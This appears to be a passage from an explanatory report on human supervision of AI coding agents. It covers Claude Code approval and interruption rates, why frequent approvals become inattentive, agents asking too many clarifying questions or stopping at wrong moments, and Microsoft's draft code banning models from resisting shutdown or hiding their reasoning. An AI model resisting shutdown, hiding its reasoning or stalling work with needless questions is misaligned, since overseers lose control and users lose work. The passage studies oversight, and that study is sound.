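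Users supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. Other explanations also fit the figures. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have found the setting that turns this off. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs that need more correction.

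People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% came because the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step personally. If those shares also hold for experienced users, these users added context or corrected the agent in about 3% of turns. The data don't show how many errors they missed.

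On Anthropic's public programming interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people relax this supervision on long tasks, where an early mistake can affect more later steps.

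A person can also be involved without paying attention. A later Anthropic report on Claude Code puts average use at 20 hours a week. An agent that asked for approval once a minute would make 1,200 requests a week. Reading each for ten seconds would take more than three hours, and if 1% of the actions were wrong, the person would have to find twelve bad requests among the 1,200. She would probably read the last hundred less carefully than the first. In the model's terms, more frequent checks can lower the chance that each one catches an error, and a person who approves without reading spends time on the checks but catches no errors.

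Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Confidence studies had already shown that many agents can tell easy tasks from hard ones to some degree. Comparing simple and complex tasks doesn't show that Claude asks at the point in a run where an answer would help most.

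Usage records can't show whether asking helped, because they don't record what would have happened if the agent had guessed. A controlled test would give agents the same incomplete instructions with and without permission to ask, then count both successes and questions. The number of questions matters because an agent that asks about everything would probably succeed more often but leave the person with much of the work. Anthropic's internal figures also lack a controlled comparison. From August to December 2025, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the agent was also improving during those months, so the figures don't show that intervening less was itself helpful.

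### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same. It opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Instead, it says, people should be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from longer runs, but the arithmetic above supports its position, at least for reversible work. The argument is weaker for irreversible actions, because intervening afterward is too late.

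Microsoft has put more emphasis on the person's power to stop the model. In September 2026 it published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The 37-page document is about keeping people in control and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

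The ban on hidden reasoning could make each check quicker and more likely to catch a mistake, since the person can see why the agent did something as well as what it did. A guaranteed power to stop the agent protects a person who is watching when it goes wrong, but if she has left it to work overnight, she still depends on the agent or the harness to call her.
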